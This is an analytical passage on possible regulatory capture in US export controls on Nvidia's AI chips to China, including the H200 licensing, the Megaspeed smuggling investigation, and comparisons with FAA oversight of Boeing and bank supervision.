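In October 2025, while Trump was deciding whether Nvidia could sell more advanced chips in China, someone from the White House asked the company for $25 million toward the president's new ballroom. Nvidia paid and asked not to be named, according to Novaknown's *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026), which draws on Huang's sworn account. The H200 announcement followed two months later. News reports such as Grande's *La revelación de Jensen Huang sobre Nvidia tras su comparecencia* (2026) correctly say that Trump accepted the sales after the donation, but this timing doesn't show that he accepted them because of it.

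Proving an exchange would take more evidence, such as a message tying the gift to the license or an official who remembered the two being discussed together. Other donors did not always get the policy they wanted, which also counts against a simple exchange. Amazon and Microsoft were both on the White House's published list of ballroom contributors, and weeks later the White House helped defeat the GAIN AI Act, which both companies supported.

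The donation could have made sense for Nvidia even without a promise in return. Suppose its executives expected an H200 license to bring $1 billion in profit. A $25 million gift would pay for itself if it raised the chance of approval by 2.5 percentage points. They might also have worried that refusing would lower the chance by that much. The sum was trivial for Nvidia, which reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion a year later.

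According to Huang, the White House asked Nvidia for the donation. That fits McChesney's idea of rent extraction better than Stigler's account, in which industry seeks favors from government. An official who controls a valuable license can ask a company for a contribution without making a threat, because the company can see the risk of refusing. Such requests are therefore harmful even if Trump did not consider the donation when he decided on the H200, since Nvidia could not have known in October that he wouldn't.

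### Shares, a stake and the choice of chief executive

The president may have had a personal financial interest in Nvidia's success. Accounts belonging to Trump bought Nvidia shares around the time he approved the H200, according to YAC News' *Trump approved Nvidia China chip sales after intelligence warning* (2026). The filings show no agreement linking the purchases, the donation and the approval. The timing is a coincidence if an outside manager chose the shares without knowing about the decision, but a president who owns shares in a company still gains when he gives it a license.

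Trump and Vice President JD Vance also pushed Nvidia's board to bring Huang back after he resigned in November 2026, according to *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back* (Stanciuc, 2026). Huang's ties to a former head of Megaspeed, the firm suspected of diverting chips, were a matter for Trump's own export control officials at BIS. It is hard for them to investigate Nvidia independently when the president has just helped restore its chief executive.

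A government stake in Nvidia would go further. Semafor reported on December 1, 2026, in an article Cameron cites, that White House officials regarded this as a serious proposal by Trump, although he had not yet raised it with the company. Trump told the New York Post that week that he had thought about it and told himself that maybe he should do it.

The 25 percent charge gives the government a financial interest only in Nvidia's licensed sales to China. An equity stake would give it an interest in all of Nvidia's business, including its sales to distributors in Malaysia and its success against AMD. If the government owned 10 percent and BIS fined Nvidia $1 billion for ignoring smuggling, the government's stake would lose about $100 million in value. An export ban would reduce the stake's value far more, which would give the government a stronger reason to avoid one. Of the arrangements Trump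 has discussed with or about Nvidia, an equity stake is the most likely to make the regulator dependent on the company in a lasting way.

### Nvidia's case for selling, and China's reluctance to buy

Huang put the Chinese market that Nvidia had left behind at about $100 billion a year. Nvidia argues that American security benefits if it regains some of that market. Chinese programmers who use Nvidia chips write software for Nvidia's system, and rewriting it for Huawei's would be expensive. Every sale also takes revenue from Huawei, which needs customers in order to improve, and gives Nvidia more to spend on its next design. If Nvidia leaves, Huawei gets a protected market of a size few companies ever have.

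The main reply is that the chips help China immediately, while the United States would have to wait years to benefit from Chinese dependence. A Chinese laboratory could train a model on H200s this winter and switch to Huawei chips when they are ready. Beijing wants its companies to make that switch anyway, so American sales may help them through the years when Chinese chips are scarce without giving Washington lasting leverage.

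Beijing's behavior offers some support to each side. Stanciuc reports that H200s piled up in Hong Kong in autumn 2026 because Chinese authorities held back import approvals. In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped selling licensed Hopper chips to China, and Nvidia left Chinese data center sales out of its forecast. If Chinese officials had seen only benefits in the H200, they would have let the chips in, so they apparently share some of Nvidia's view that imports hurt Huawei. But Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell 3.4 million chips, which suggests that Chinese companies badly wanted the computing power.

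The reluctance also weakens the idea that Huang got a good deal. He won the right to sell a chip he wasn't sure China would accept, and Nvidia's $2.4 billion quarter was about 2 percent of its revenue.

### Capture, rent extraction or both?

It matters a lot whether the bargaining left Nvidia better or worse off, and the answer differs for the H20 and the H200. Suppose each model brings in $10 billion in sales and costs $3 billion to make and sell.

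| Chip | Profit before the bargaining | Profit after it |
|---|---|---|
| H20, at a 15 percent share | $7 billion, with no license needed | $5.5 billion |
| H200, at a 25 percent share | Nothing, because BIS would not license it | $4.5 billion |

The government stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 to China, then allowed sales again in return for a share of the revenue. It seems more likely that Trump saw he could charge for lifting an existing restriction than that the government imposed it to extract rent. Officials had planned the restriction for months, apparently for security reasons, and nobody is known to have mentioned a share of the revenue until the summer.

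Nvidia paid for permission to sell the H200 in China, which it had never been allowed to do. That is much closer to buying a favor. Whether it counts as capture depends on the answers to the four questions.

Nvidia wanted to sell its better chips in China, at a low rate and with lighter customer checks. Huang had been making the general request for months before the decision, and the lobbying that CBS News describes had the same aim.

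The rule moved a long way in Nvidia's favor, from a presumption of denial to licenses for about 580,000 H200s within five months. But Nvidia did not get permission to sell Blackwell chips, and it paid a revenue share ten percentage points higher than Huang had offered.

The evidence that Nvidia caused the move is better than for the AI Diffusion Rule or the GAIN AI Act, because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has described negotiating with Trump, who made the decision. But Huang's account covers only the revenue share, not the decision to allow the sales. Trump might have wanted to allow them anyway, since he saw them as an opportunity for the United States, his adviser David Sacks had long argued for keeping China dependent on American chips, and he had a trade truce with Beijing to protect. Huang may well have persuaded Trump and Sacks to favor the sales in the first place, but nobody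 has shown that he did.

**Did the change harm the rule's stated purpose?** BIS began restricting these chips in 2022 to keep the most advanced computing power out of China. If AMD's 300,000 chips were MI325Xs, the approvals cover the equivalent of nearly a million H100s, or about 5 percent of all the AI computing power that chip designers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The actual harm is smaller so far, mostly because the Chinese authorities held up chips that BIS had already cleared. At $25,000 a chip, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales would be fewer than 100,000 H200s, some of which may still be in Hong Kong.

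The H200 decision is probably a case of weak capture under Carpenter and Moss's standard. The main doubt is whether industry influence caused the decision. The capture would be weak because BIS kept Blackwell chips out of China, so the controls still do more good than harm.

The small number of firms mattered because a president can negotiate in person with one exporter but not with 300. If he tried to negotiate with 300, their rates would soon leak and he would have to explain why some paid less. AMD then got 300,000 chips approved under the same rule, at the same 25 percent, without any known negotiation of its own, much as Olson's theory would predict.

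## How far does export enforcement depend on Nvidia?

An export license does little good unless BIS can check whether the buyer followed its terms. BIS must also track chips that need no license, which until November 2026 included most chips sold in Southeast Asia. It does both with a small staff, and its investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, is the best public test of how well it does this work. BIS opened that case without any known help from Nvidia, but what happened after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the agency is still in dispute.

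### A small agency and a large number of chips

Congress raised BIS's budget from $191 million in fiscal 2025 to about $235 million in fiscal 2026. Nvidia now takes in $235 million every four and a half hours. BIS has fewer than 600 employees to cover machine tools and missile parts as well as chips. In 2025 it had about a dozen export control officers posted abroad, and the one in Singapore was responsible for most of Southeast Asia.

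In an end-use check, an officer visits a buyer to see whether a product is where it should be and is being used as the buyer said it would be. BIS completes roughly 1,000 to 1,500 of these a year across all controlled goods. Chip designers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, far too many to check one by one, but AI chips mostly sit in large buildings. If BIS spent a tenth of its checks on data centers with 10,000 chips each, it could visit sites holding at least a million chips a year. This concentration is the advantage Sastry and colleagues had in mind. Checks can't reach chips in places BIS doesn't know about, though, and in China BIS can't visit a buyer without the commerce ministry's cooperation.

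An inspector also needs to know which chips to look for. Suppose a data center should hold 10,000 chips and 1,000 of them are missing. Counting the rest could take days. But if the inspector has the seller's list of serial numbers, she can ask to see 50 chips chosen at random from it. The chance that all 50 are there is about 0.5 percent (0.9^50), so she would almost certainly discover the problem in an afternoon.

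| What enforcers need to know | Who has the records | Other ways to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Who bought the chips | Nvidia for direct sales; server makers and distributors for the rest | Import records, bank transfers |
| Which serial numbers went to whom | Nvidia and the server makers | Few |
| Where the chips were delivered | Whoever shipped them | Freight and import records |
| Which chips have had repairs or support | Nvidia and the server makers | Few |
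| Who is using the chips | The data center's operator | Site visits, interviews, foreign police |

BIS can demand most of these records. Exporters have to keep them for five years and produce them on request, and BIS can issue subpoenas. Its dependence on Nvidia is more practical than legal, because BIS has to know what to ask for and judge whether the answer is complete. Even if Nvidia cooperated fully, it couldn't answer everything, because many of its chips reach customers inside other companies' servers.

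### How the Megaspeed case began

The Commerce Department's own monitoring for diverted chips detected suspicious activity, and the department opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, according to a joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.

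Megaspeed was a very large customer, acquiring more than 136,000 GPUs from 2023 onward, in hardware worth $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026). If those GPUs were all as fast as an H100, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about three weeks. Nobody has publicly proved that Megaspeed diverted any of them to China, and prosecutors have announced no charges against it.

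The start of the case supports the optimists about concentrated industries. BIS identified Megaspeed as a suspicious buyer about a year after its purchases began, and Nvidia stopped selling to it only after BIS asked for Nvidia's records, so the regulator seems to have warned the company. But Megaspeed had been buying for about two years by the time BIS asked. With so few chip designers to contact, BIS could have asked much sooner.

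### Nvidia's call to the head of BIS

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, gave his account in a closed interview on December 2, 2026. According to *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority, Teter said he learned from an email in 2025 that Jensen Huang and two other senior Nvidia executives had met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer to discuss the Singaporean government's investigation of her. He said he understood that Nvidia's executives wanted him to find out what was going on.

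Teter then spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer, probably within days. Shortly afterward he told Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, about Nvidia's "strange issue", and Kessler directed him to the enforcement officials on the case. When Teter asked them, they said it would be "highly unusual" to give him information about an ongoing investigation.

The New York Times had already reported the agents' side, and Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) reprints much of that article. Agents often talk to lawyers for a company involved in a case, but these agents were alarmed because Teter wrote in the email that Kessler, their own superior, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, some agents thought Kessler had broken procedure and might have tainted the case.

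Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), a running record of allegations and replies, dates the contact to August 2025. It also includes an unnamed Commerce official's account, which is more favorable to Kessler. According to the official, staff turned down a meeting with Nvidia and forwarded the company's emails to Kessler, who told them within hours to handle the case "strictly by the book".

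Nvidia had legitimate reasons to ask. When a multibillion-dollar customer is under investigation, a general counsel needs to know whether his own company is in trouble. But the timing was poor, because Teter had just spoken to the chief executive under investigation, and Nvidia's sales records were evidence in the case. The request may also have had a personal motive. Jensen Huang later acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, a suspected Chinese spy. Lawmakers asked Teter whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favor to her, and he answered that one "must consider the possibility".

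The agents apparently told Nvidia nothing, which is how an independent enforcement office should behave. Kessler's part is harder to defend, even though referring a caller to the right staff is ordinary courtesy. Few other exporters could call the head of BIS to ask about someone else's investigation, and Nvidia presumably could because he already dealt with the company so often on licenses.

### Why the case left Commerce

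Later in 2025 Commerce stopped work on Megaspeed and the Justice Department took over. There are three explanations:

- People familiar with the matter told the New York Times that officials moved the case to protect it, because Kessler's contact with Nvidia might have compromised it.
- The New York Times also reported, according to the tracker, that Commerce paused its work because the Justice Department asked it to.
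- The two departments' joint statement mentions neither Teter nor Kessler, and simply places the transfer after the June inspection.

All three explanations could be true. BIS can impose fines but can't prosecute crimes, so its most serious cases normally go to the Justice Department. The timing slightly weakens the first explanation, because Teter made contact in August and the halt came late in the year, according to the New York Times, which is a long delay for an emergency.

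The transfer doesn't explain everything, because BIS can blacklist a foreign company while prosecutors work on a criminal case. Prosecutors sometimes ask an agency to hold back so that a suspect doesn't learn of an investigation, but Megaspeed had known about this one since June. According to the tracker, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 13, 2026, that "Commerce has the pen". Three days later, President Trump said of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, "He might have delayed it." The joint statement came out the next morning and praised Lutnick's department for excellent work.

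Megaspeed may also have been one stalled case among many. Insiders told CBS News that Lutnick and his deputies impeded investigations of Nvidia chip smuggling (*Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*). Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes CBS's finding that dozens of investigations nearly stopped in 2025, and that frustrated Commerce investigators began sending cases to the FBI. One former official said, "Cases died inside Commerce." An earlier CBS News report, *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), includes similar complaints from former employees.

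Lutnick called the CBS report "fake news". A Commerce spokesperson said the department had been "aggressively enforcing its rules" and had followed proper procedure. Most of the accusers are anonymous and some have left the department, so they may have grievances against its leaders.

If CBS is right, Teter's email can't be the main reason for the slowdown, because one email about one customer would not have stopped dozens of cases. The administration's trade talks with China are a more likely cause. They ran through most of 2025, and a string of chip cases would have made them more awkward. There is evidence that Nvidia asked officials about a case, but none that it asked them to drop one.

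Singapore's government asked Washington for help with its own Megaspeed investigation in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance". Singapore's police can enter a building and question its managers without an American company's cooperation, so a US regulator that wants sources of information other than Nvidia has good reason to help them.

### What Nvidia told the government

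Accounts differ on when Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. According to the joint statement, Megaspeed went on the "no sell" list in June 2025, but Teter testified that he ordered the block in October. There may have been two steps, such as a stop on direct sales followed by a wider ban. Either way, the four-month gap could mean $400 million of hardware, because Megaspeed's purchases averaged about $100 million a month even if they were spread from the start of 2023 to late 2026.

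Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after the 2025 cutoff, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). At the average price Megaspeed had paid, that would be about 23,000 GPUs, or fewer if they were the newest models. Nvidia maintains that it cut Megaspeed off in 2025.

Teter's testimony suggests how both claims could be true. He said Nvidia had blocked companies in Alice Huang's network since November, but indicated that it may not have told the server makers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia. If Nvidia also didn't tell the server makers about the 2025 block, Megaspeed could have kept buying Nvidia chips from them. That would be a serious compliance failure, but it wouldn't mean that Nvidia had lied.

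Stanciuc reports that an Nvidia lawyer also told a White House official that Alice Huang was "not as important" at Megaspeed as she claimed. The joint statement calls her the chief executive. The lawyer may have believed what he said, and a title can exaggerate real power. Still, an official who relied only on Nvidia would have underrated her. The BIS agents who interviewed her in June 2025 were better placed to judge her role.

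According to the committee's summary, Teter indicated that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to confirm the location of up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. How serious that is depends on how many chips the customer had. Fifty would be negligible for a company with 136,000 GPUs but alarming for one with 200. Fifty missing from a random sample of 100 would be extremely serious for a company of any size. A company that has to decide for itself when missing chips become suspicious has a commercial reason to set the threshold high. BIS could remove that incentive by setting the threshold itself.

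### Who answers for compliance at Nvidia

On December 1, 2026, the day before Teter's interview, lawmakers questioned Jensen Huang under oath for nearly 12 hours. He repeatedly named Teter as the person responsible for export compliance, checks on customers and dealings with government agencies, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much it had earned from those sales, what checks it had made or why it had stopped selling. He said he used to think Megaspeed had "good operations".

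According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times. The chairmen want Congress to pass chip legislation this year and chose excerpts that support that goal. The count is less damning than it sounds, since careful witnesses under oath often say such things, and the chief executive of a company this size can't know every customer. But Megaspeed had spent more than $4 billion, and Huang had personally met its chief executive about an investigation. The Wall Street Journal's *Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang’s Marathon Interview With Lawmakers* (2026) also found him largely evasive.

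*Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, describing how Huang had pointed to Teter: "The buck stops here." BIS can usually fine a company for an illegal export even if no one knew it was illegal, but prosecutors need to prove a willful violation, which depends on what people knew. If the chief executive leaves compliance to his lawyer, and the lawyer learns by email of the chief executive's meetings with a suspect, it becomes hard to show that any one person knew enough to have acted willfully.

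Teter's range of duties is itself a weakness. He oversees Nvidia's legal, lobbying and compliance work, according to AFP's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Faces US Congress as CEO Deflects Scrutiny* (2026). So the executive who asks officials for looser rules also answers their questions about missing chips. At Kessler's request, he also passed Chinese companies' edits to the draft H200 license conditions back to the government, according to the committee's summary of his testimony. When lawmakers asked whether some of the proposed intermediaries for those sales might be smuggling fronts, he questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. That is a remarkable view for a head of compliance, because the licenses are supposed to keep the chips from China's military.

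Some evidence of Nvidia's dealings with officials may no longer exist. According to *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (Mollman, 2026), Huang named Trump and Lutnick as his two main contacts in the administration and said that he routinely deleted messages. He could not recall whether he had deleted any from either man. He usually spoke to Trump alone by phone. Private calls are legal, but outsiders have no record that would show whether Huang ever raised an investigation in one.

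### The president and Nvidia's chief executive

Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, and Nvidia's board brought him back on November 23. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that Trump assured the board between those dates that Huang posed no risk to national security. The White House told Newsweek that the president was "totally involved", and its communications director added, "We have to protect our geniuses."

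The Justice and Commerce Departments were still investigating whether buyers of Nvidia's chips had illegally sent them on to China. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) records that the president had already said publicly, on November 9, that he hadn't heard of Huang doing anything wrong. A week after Huang's return, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. That may well be correct, but prosecutors would have found it awkward to report anything else, and outsiders can't tell whether the department cleared Huang and Nvidia honestly or because it was convenient.

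Trump's stated reason was that the country has few people as brilliant as Huang and needs them to keep its technological lead. This resembles the problem of empty threats that Laffont and Tirole noted, except that here the government was unwilling to lose even one executive. A BIS agent considering a severe penalty for Nvidia would have to wonder whether the penalty would stand.

### Signs of independence

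The government has still kept up some pressure. The Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness in its chip smuggling investigations, according to a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc cites. A subpoena lets prosecutors obtain Nvidia's records even if the company doesn't cooperate voluntarily, but witness status does not make it a target. Nash reports that Commerce had also placed restrictions on seven Asian firms by late November.

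Since Trump returned to office, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations over what the two departments describe as billions of dollars' worth of smuggled semiconductors. In one case, they indicted two Americans and two Chinese nationals over $3.89 million in wire transfers from China and about 400 Nvidia A100s, older chips that together equal only about 125 H100s (The National, 2025). The case shows that investigators can trace payments through banks, which have no stake in chip sales.

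These prosecutions are consistent with the CBS report. If Commerce's investigators were sending their cases to the FBI, one would expect a substantial number of Justice Department prosecutions.

The departments also reported that export control penalties had risen eighteen-fold over the Biden administration's. That figure covers every kind of export, but some of the money came from large American companies. In July 2025 Cadence, one of three firms that dominate chip design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. A dominant supplier can therefore face a heavy fine, but the settlement left Cadence in business and free to export, which is broadly consistent with the theory of empty threats. No chip designer has yet paid a comparable penalty over AI chips.

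Congress has been the toughest on Nvidia. Republican chairmen and senior Democrats questioned Huang and Teter together. By Trump's account, Republicans at the Senate hearing on December 3 were as rough on Huang as Democrats were. Senior Democrats on two tax committees have opened an inquiry into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026) reports that others are examining whether Nvidia's contacts with Commerce affected the Megaspeed case. Lutnick is due to testify on December 17, and the Senate Banking Committee has authorized a subpoena in case he doesn't appear.

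Much of this came only after the scandal. In June 2026 the same committee wanted Nvidia to appear at a hearing on AI, and the company declined in a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren (Nvidia, 2026). The Megaspeed investigation was about two years old by then, and Commerce had stopped working on it months before. Congress could have questioned witnesses about it under oath at any time, but few members knew there was a reason to.

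### Where the dependence lies

BIS depends on Nvidia for information less than one might expect. It noticed Megaspeed through its own monitoring, Singapore's police helped it gain access to the company, and Bloomberg's reporters found $787 million of later imports without any legal powers. Nvidia's sales records still matter, particularly the serial numbers, but BIS can compel Nvidia to produce them. The server makers may be the more serious gap in BIS's information, because they know which customers received many of the chips and nobody has yet questioned them in public.

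In the Megaspeed case, BIS relied on Nvidia as a go-between with Chinese buyers, which an agency with more staff and its own contacts in China wouldn't need to do. There is no sign that BIS also relied on Nvidia's money or technical skills.

The evidence is strongest for political dependence, which comes from the government's wish for Nvidia to succeed and affects the investigators' superiors far more than the investigators. The agents refused to discuss the case with Teter and, if CBS is right, went to the FBI when their superiors got in the way. But Kessler took Teter's call, and the president vouched for Nvidia's chief executive during an open investigation of its customers. More inspectors would help BIS find missing chips, but they would report to the same superiors.

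The Megaspeed case isn't proven capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Nvidia asked the agents for information, and they refused. The slowdown at Commerce probably harmed the purpose of the controls, but nobody has shown that Nvidia caused it. The Justice Department's investigation could change that judgment, because Teter's emails and Kessler's replies presumably still exist, even if some of Huang's messages don't.

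## What happened in other industries with few regulated firms?

BIS has been licensing AI chips for only four years, and people still dispute much of what happened inside the Commerce Department in 2025. Other American regulators have dealt with powerful companies for decades, and official inquiries have examined the regulators' files. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on Boeing employees to check Boeing's planes. Bank examiners have worked from desks inside the largest banks. The Minerals Management Service collected royalties from the oil companies whose rigs it inspected. Investigators studied all three because something had gone badly wrong, so these cases can show how dependence works but not how often it ends in disaster.

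### How Boeing checks its own planes

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some Boeing employees act on its behalf. A new design goes through roughly four steps:

1. Boeing and the FAA agree on the safety rules that apply and on the tests or calculations that will show the plane meets them.
2. The FAA decides which checks to make itself and which to delegate.
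3. Authorized representatives, who are Boeing employees with FAA powers, make the delegated checks and sign that the design complies.
4. The FAA approves the design. Each finished plane then needs its own airworthiness certificate, and for many years Boeing's representatives issued those too.

The FAA used to choose the Boeing employees who did certification work on its behalf. From 2009 Boeing chose them, and they reported to Boeing managers. By the time of the 737 MAX there were more than a thousand of them, and the FAA office that oversaw them had a few dozen staff.

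The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. One of the planes crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX* (2020). In both crashes, new software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because one sensor gave a false reading.

Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure spent 18 months investigating. Their final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), describes how Boeing assumed that pilots would react to the software within four seconds. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Several authorized representatives knew about the test and did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives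 who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

This is technical dependence, because the FAA didn't know what Boeing knew. But the investigators also found cases in which FAA engineers had identified a problem and FAA managers overruled them in Boeing's favor. More engineers would not have helped if managers overruled them too. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix the software, but still let it fly while Boeing worked on the fix. When the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure announced the report, it quoted the report's phrase "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

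### What changed after the 737 MAX

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve each of Boeing's representatives. The FAA can't delegate checks on a critical system until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and a supervisor who interferes with a representative can be fined.

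The 2020 law mostly covered aircraft design, but the next failure was in manufacturing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in midair because workers had not put back four bolts. The National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed Boeing, but listed the FAA's weak audits as a contributing cause. A month after the accident, an expert group created by the law concluded that Boeing managers could still retaliate against representatives, for instance through their pay.

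In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, partly because an employee had pressed a representative to approve a MAX that the representative thought did not meet the standards. The proposed fine was less than half an hour's revenue for Boeing. A limit on production cost the company far more. The FAA capped MAX output at 38 planes a month after the panel accident and had raised the cap to 47 by the summer of 2026 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). At an assumed $50 million a plane, the nine extra planes bring in $450 million a month. The cap is a good answer to the problem of empty threats because it hurt the only American maker of large airliners without closing it.

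The FAA took over certifying finished MAX jets in 2019 and 787s in 2022. It gave Boeing back part of the work in September 2025, with company and government inspectors taking alternate weeks, and the rest in July 2026. The FAA said that over eight months the two groups had reported "comparable production quality findings", according to Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026). Alternating weeks is a good test because both groups see planes from the same factory. But Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own. The result shows that they can do the job well when they know they are being compared, but it's less certain that they will keep doing so now that the comparison has ended.

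BIS doesn't depend on Nvidia's engineers this much. It might if the Chip Security Act passes and Commerce accepts location reports from Nvidia's own tracking software. Boeing's record suggests that Nvidia's engineers might report honestly if someone checked a sample of their work, and that the pressure to cut corners would come from managers trying to make sales.

Aviation also has a safeguard that export control lacks, because Boeing loses sales when its planes are unsafe. The MAX grounding lasted 20 months in the United States and cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. Foreign regulators also made their own decisions, and China grounded the plane two days before the FAA did. Export controls protect people who don't buy the product, and Nvidia loses sales by obeying them strictly. A Chinese company with smuggled H100s has no complaint against Nvidia, and any harm to American security may never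 be traceable to a particular shipment.

### Examiners with desks inside the bank

Examiners visit a small bank every year or so and see many other banks in between. A giant bank's risks change daily, so supervisors have given each of the largest banks a resident team. These teams get information quickly, but they see the same bankers every day and have little to compare them with. This problem exists only because the banks are so few and so large.

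In late spring 2009, after the financial crisis, William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim of Columbia Business School to study what the bank's supervisors had missed. Beim (2014) later described the request to a Senate committee. Dudley had come from Goldman Sachs, one of the banks the New York Fed supervised, and to his credit he commissioned the study and gave Beim a free hand.

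PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) says that Beim's report described groupthink and layers of review that weakened examiners' findings. Several people told him that supervisors had shown banks "excessive deference" and so had looked for problems, and followed up on them, less aggressively. One supervisor described his own experience as regulatory capture. According to Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*, the resident examiners needed good relations with bankers to get information and often thought that avoiding confrontation would help.

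This evidence comes from interviews after a disaster, when people tend to see warning signs they missed at the time. Beim also found that examiners were afraid of making a mistake or contradicting their bosses. That isn't industry influence, since it happens in many offices that have no contact with banks. The report gives clearer evidence that the supervisor was weak than that the banks set out to weaken it, and Carpenter and Moss would want evidence of that intent.

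The complaints resurfaced, however, at a U.S. Senate hearing in 2014, where the chairman cited former employees' accounts of the teams at JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs and suggested that the New York Fed had returned to business as usual. The best known of them, Carmen Segarra, had secretly recorded her colleagues before the New York Fed fired her in 2012. The New York Fed rejected her account, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

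BIS does not station staff at Nvidia, and in the Megaspeed case the close relationships were above the level of its agents, who kept their distance. Rotating staff would therefore do little for BIS. The two agencies are more alike in how senior staff handled their subordinates' work. Beim described junior examiners whose findings were weakened as they passed up the hierarchy, and former Commerce investigators told CBS News that their cases stalled under their superiors. Because officials either approve a shipment or don't, a license decision is at least easier to check afterward than years of private conversations with a bank.

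### Two examiners for the same bank

The best measurements also come from banking. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) studied state-chartered American banks. A state agency and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), take turns examining most of these banks and rate them from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure). A fixed schedule decides whose turn it is, so neither agency can choose to examine the healthier banks, and any consistent difference in how the two rate the same bank comes from the examiners.

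Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners, who often raised it again on the next visit. The gap was widest at banks where the Federal Reserve was the federal partner and made 76 percent of the downgrades. Banks also reported worse loans and lower profits when federal examiners were in charge, presumably because those examiners made them admit losses.

Banks with relatively lenient state examiners were more likely to get into severe trouble later, according to a 2013 version of a paper by Agarwal and colleagues. The leniency seems to have done harm, though a tougher examiner isn't necessarily right.

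In the 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues thought that capture by industry could explain some of the differences between states. By 2013 they had found no support for corruption, including the idea that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of a job. They pointed instead to the weight that state examiners gave to the local economy, and to differences in staffing and funding. An official who worries about local jobs may hesitate to make a struggling bank cut its lending, even if no banker has asked for leniency.

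The study's conclusion changed between versions, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on either one. State officials also doubted the study, and their association, CSBS (2012), commented on the first draft. One objection was that two of the four authors worked for Federal Reserve banks, whose examiners looked good in the results. That's a fair point about motive, but it doesn't explain why the ratings changed with the schedule.

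### Do examiners go easy on future employers?

In another 2014 study, three of the same economists, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, used online résumés to follow people moving between bank regulators and private employers. More examiners left for the industry when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what we would expect if they were trading leniency for jobs. The economists thought this was because strict and complicated rules make a regulator's knowledge more valuable to banks. On that account, an ambitious examiner has a reason to be tough, or at least to make the rules hard to follow.

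Patent examiners seem to behave differently. Tabakovic and Wollmann found in 2018 that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. An examiner decides individual applications from identifiable companies, and a single decision can be worth a lot to one of them. BIS licensing officers do similar work, so the patent study is probably the better guide to H200 licenses. The résumé study may be the better guide to the officials who write rules on thresholds and data centers, since few people outside BIS understand those rules.

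Agencies could learn more about this with little effort by reviewing the past work of staff who leave. Mondaq's *GAO Recommends Enhancements to FDIC Risk Supervision* reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDIC had no process for deciding when to review the files of examiners who had accepted jobs at banks it regulated. Nobody has published a comparable study of BIS.

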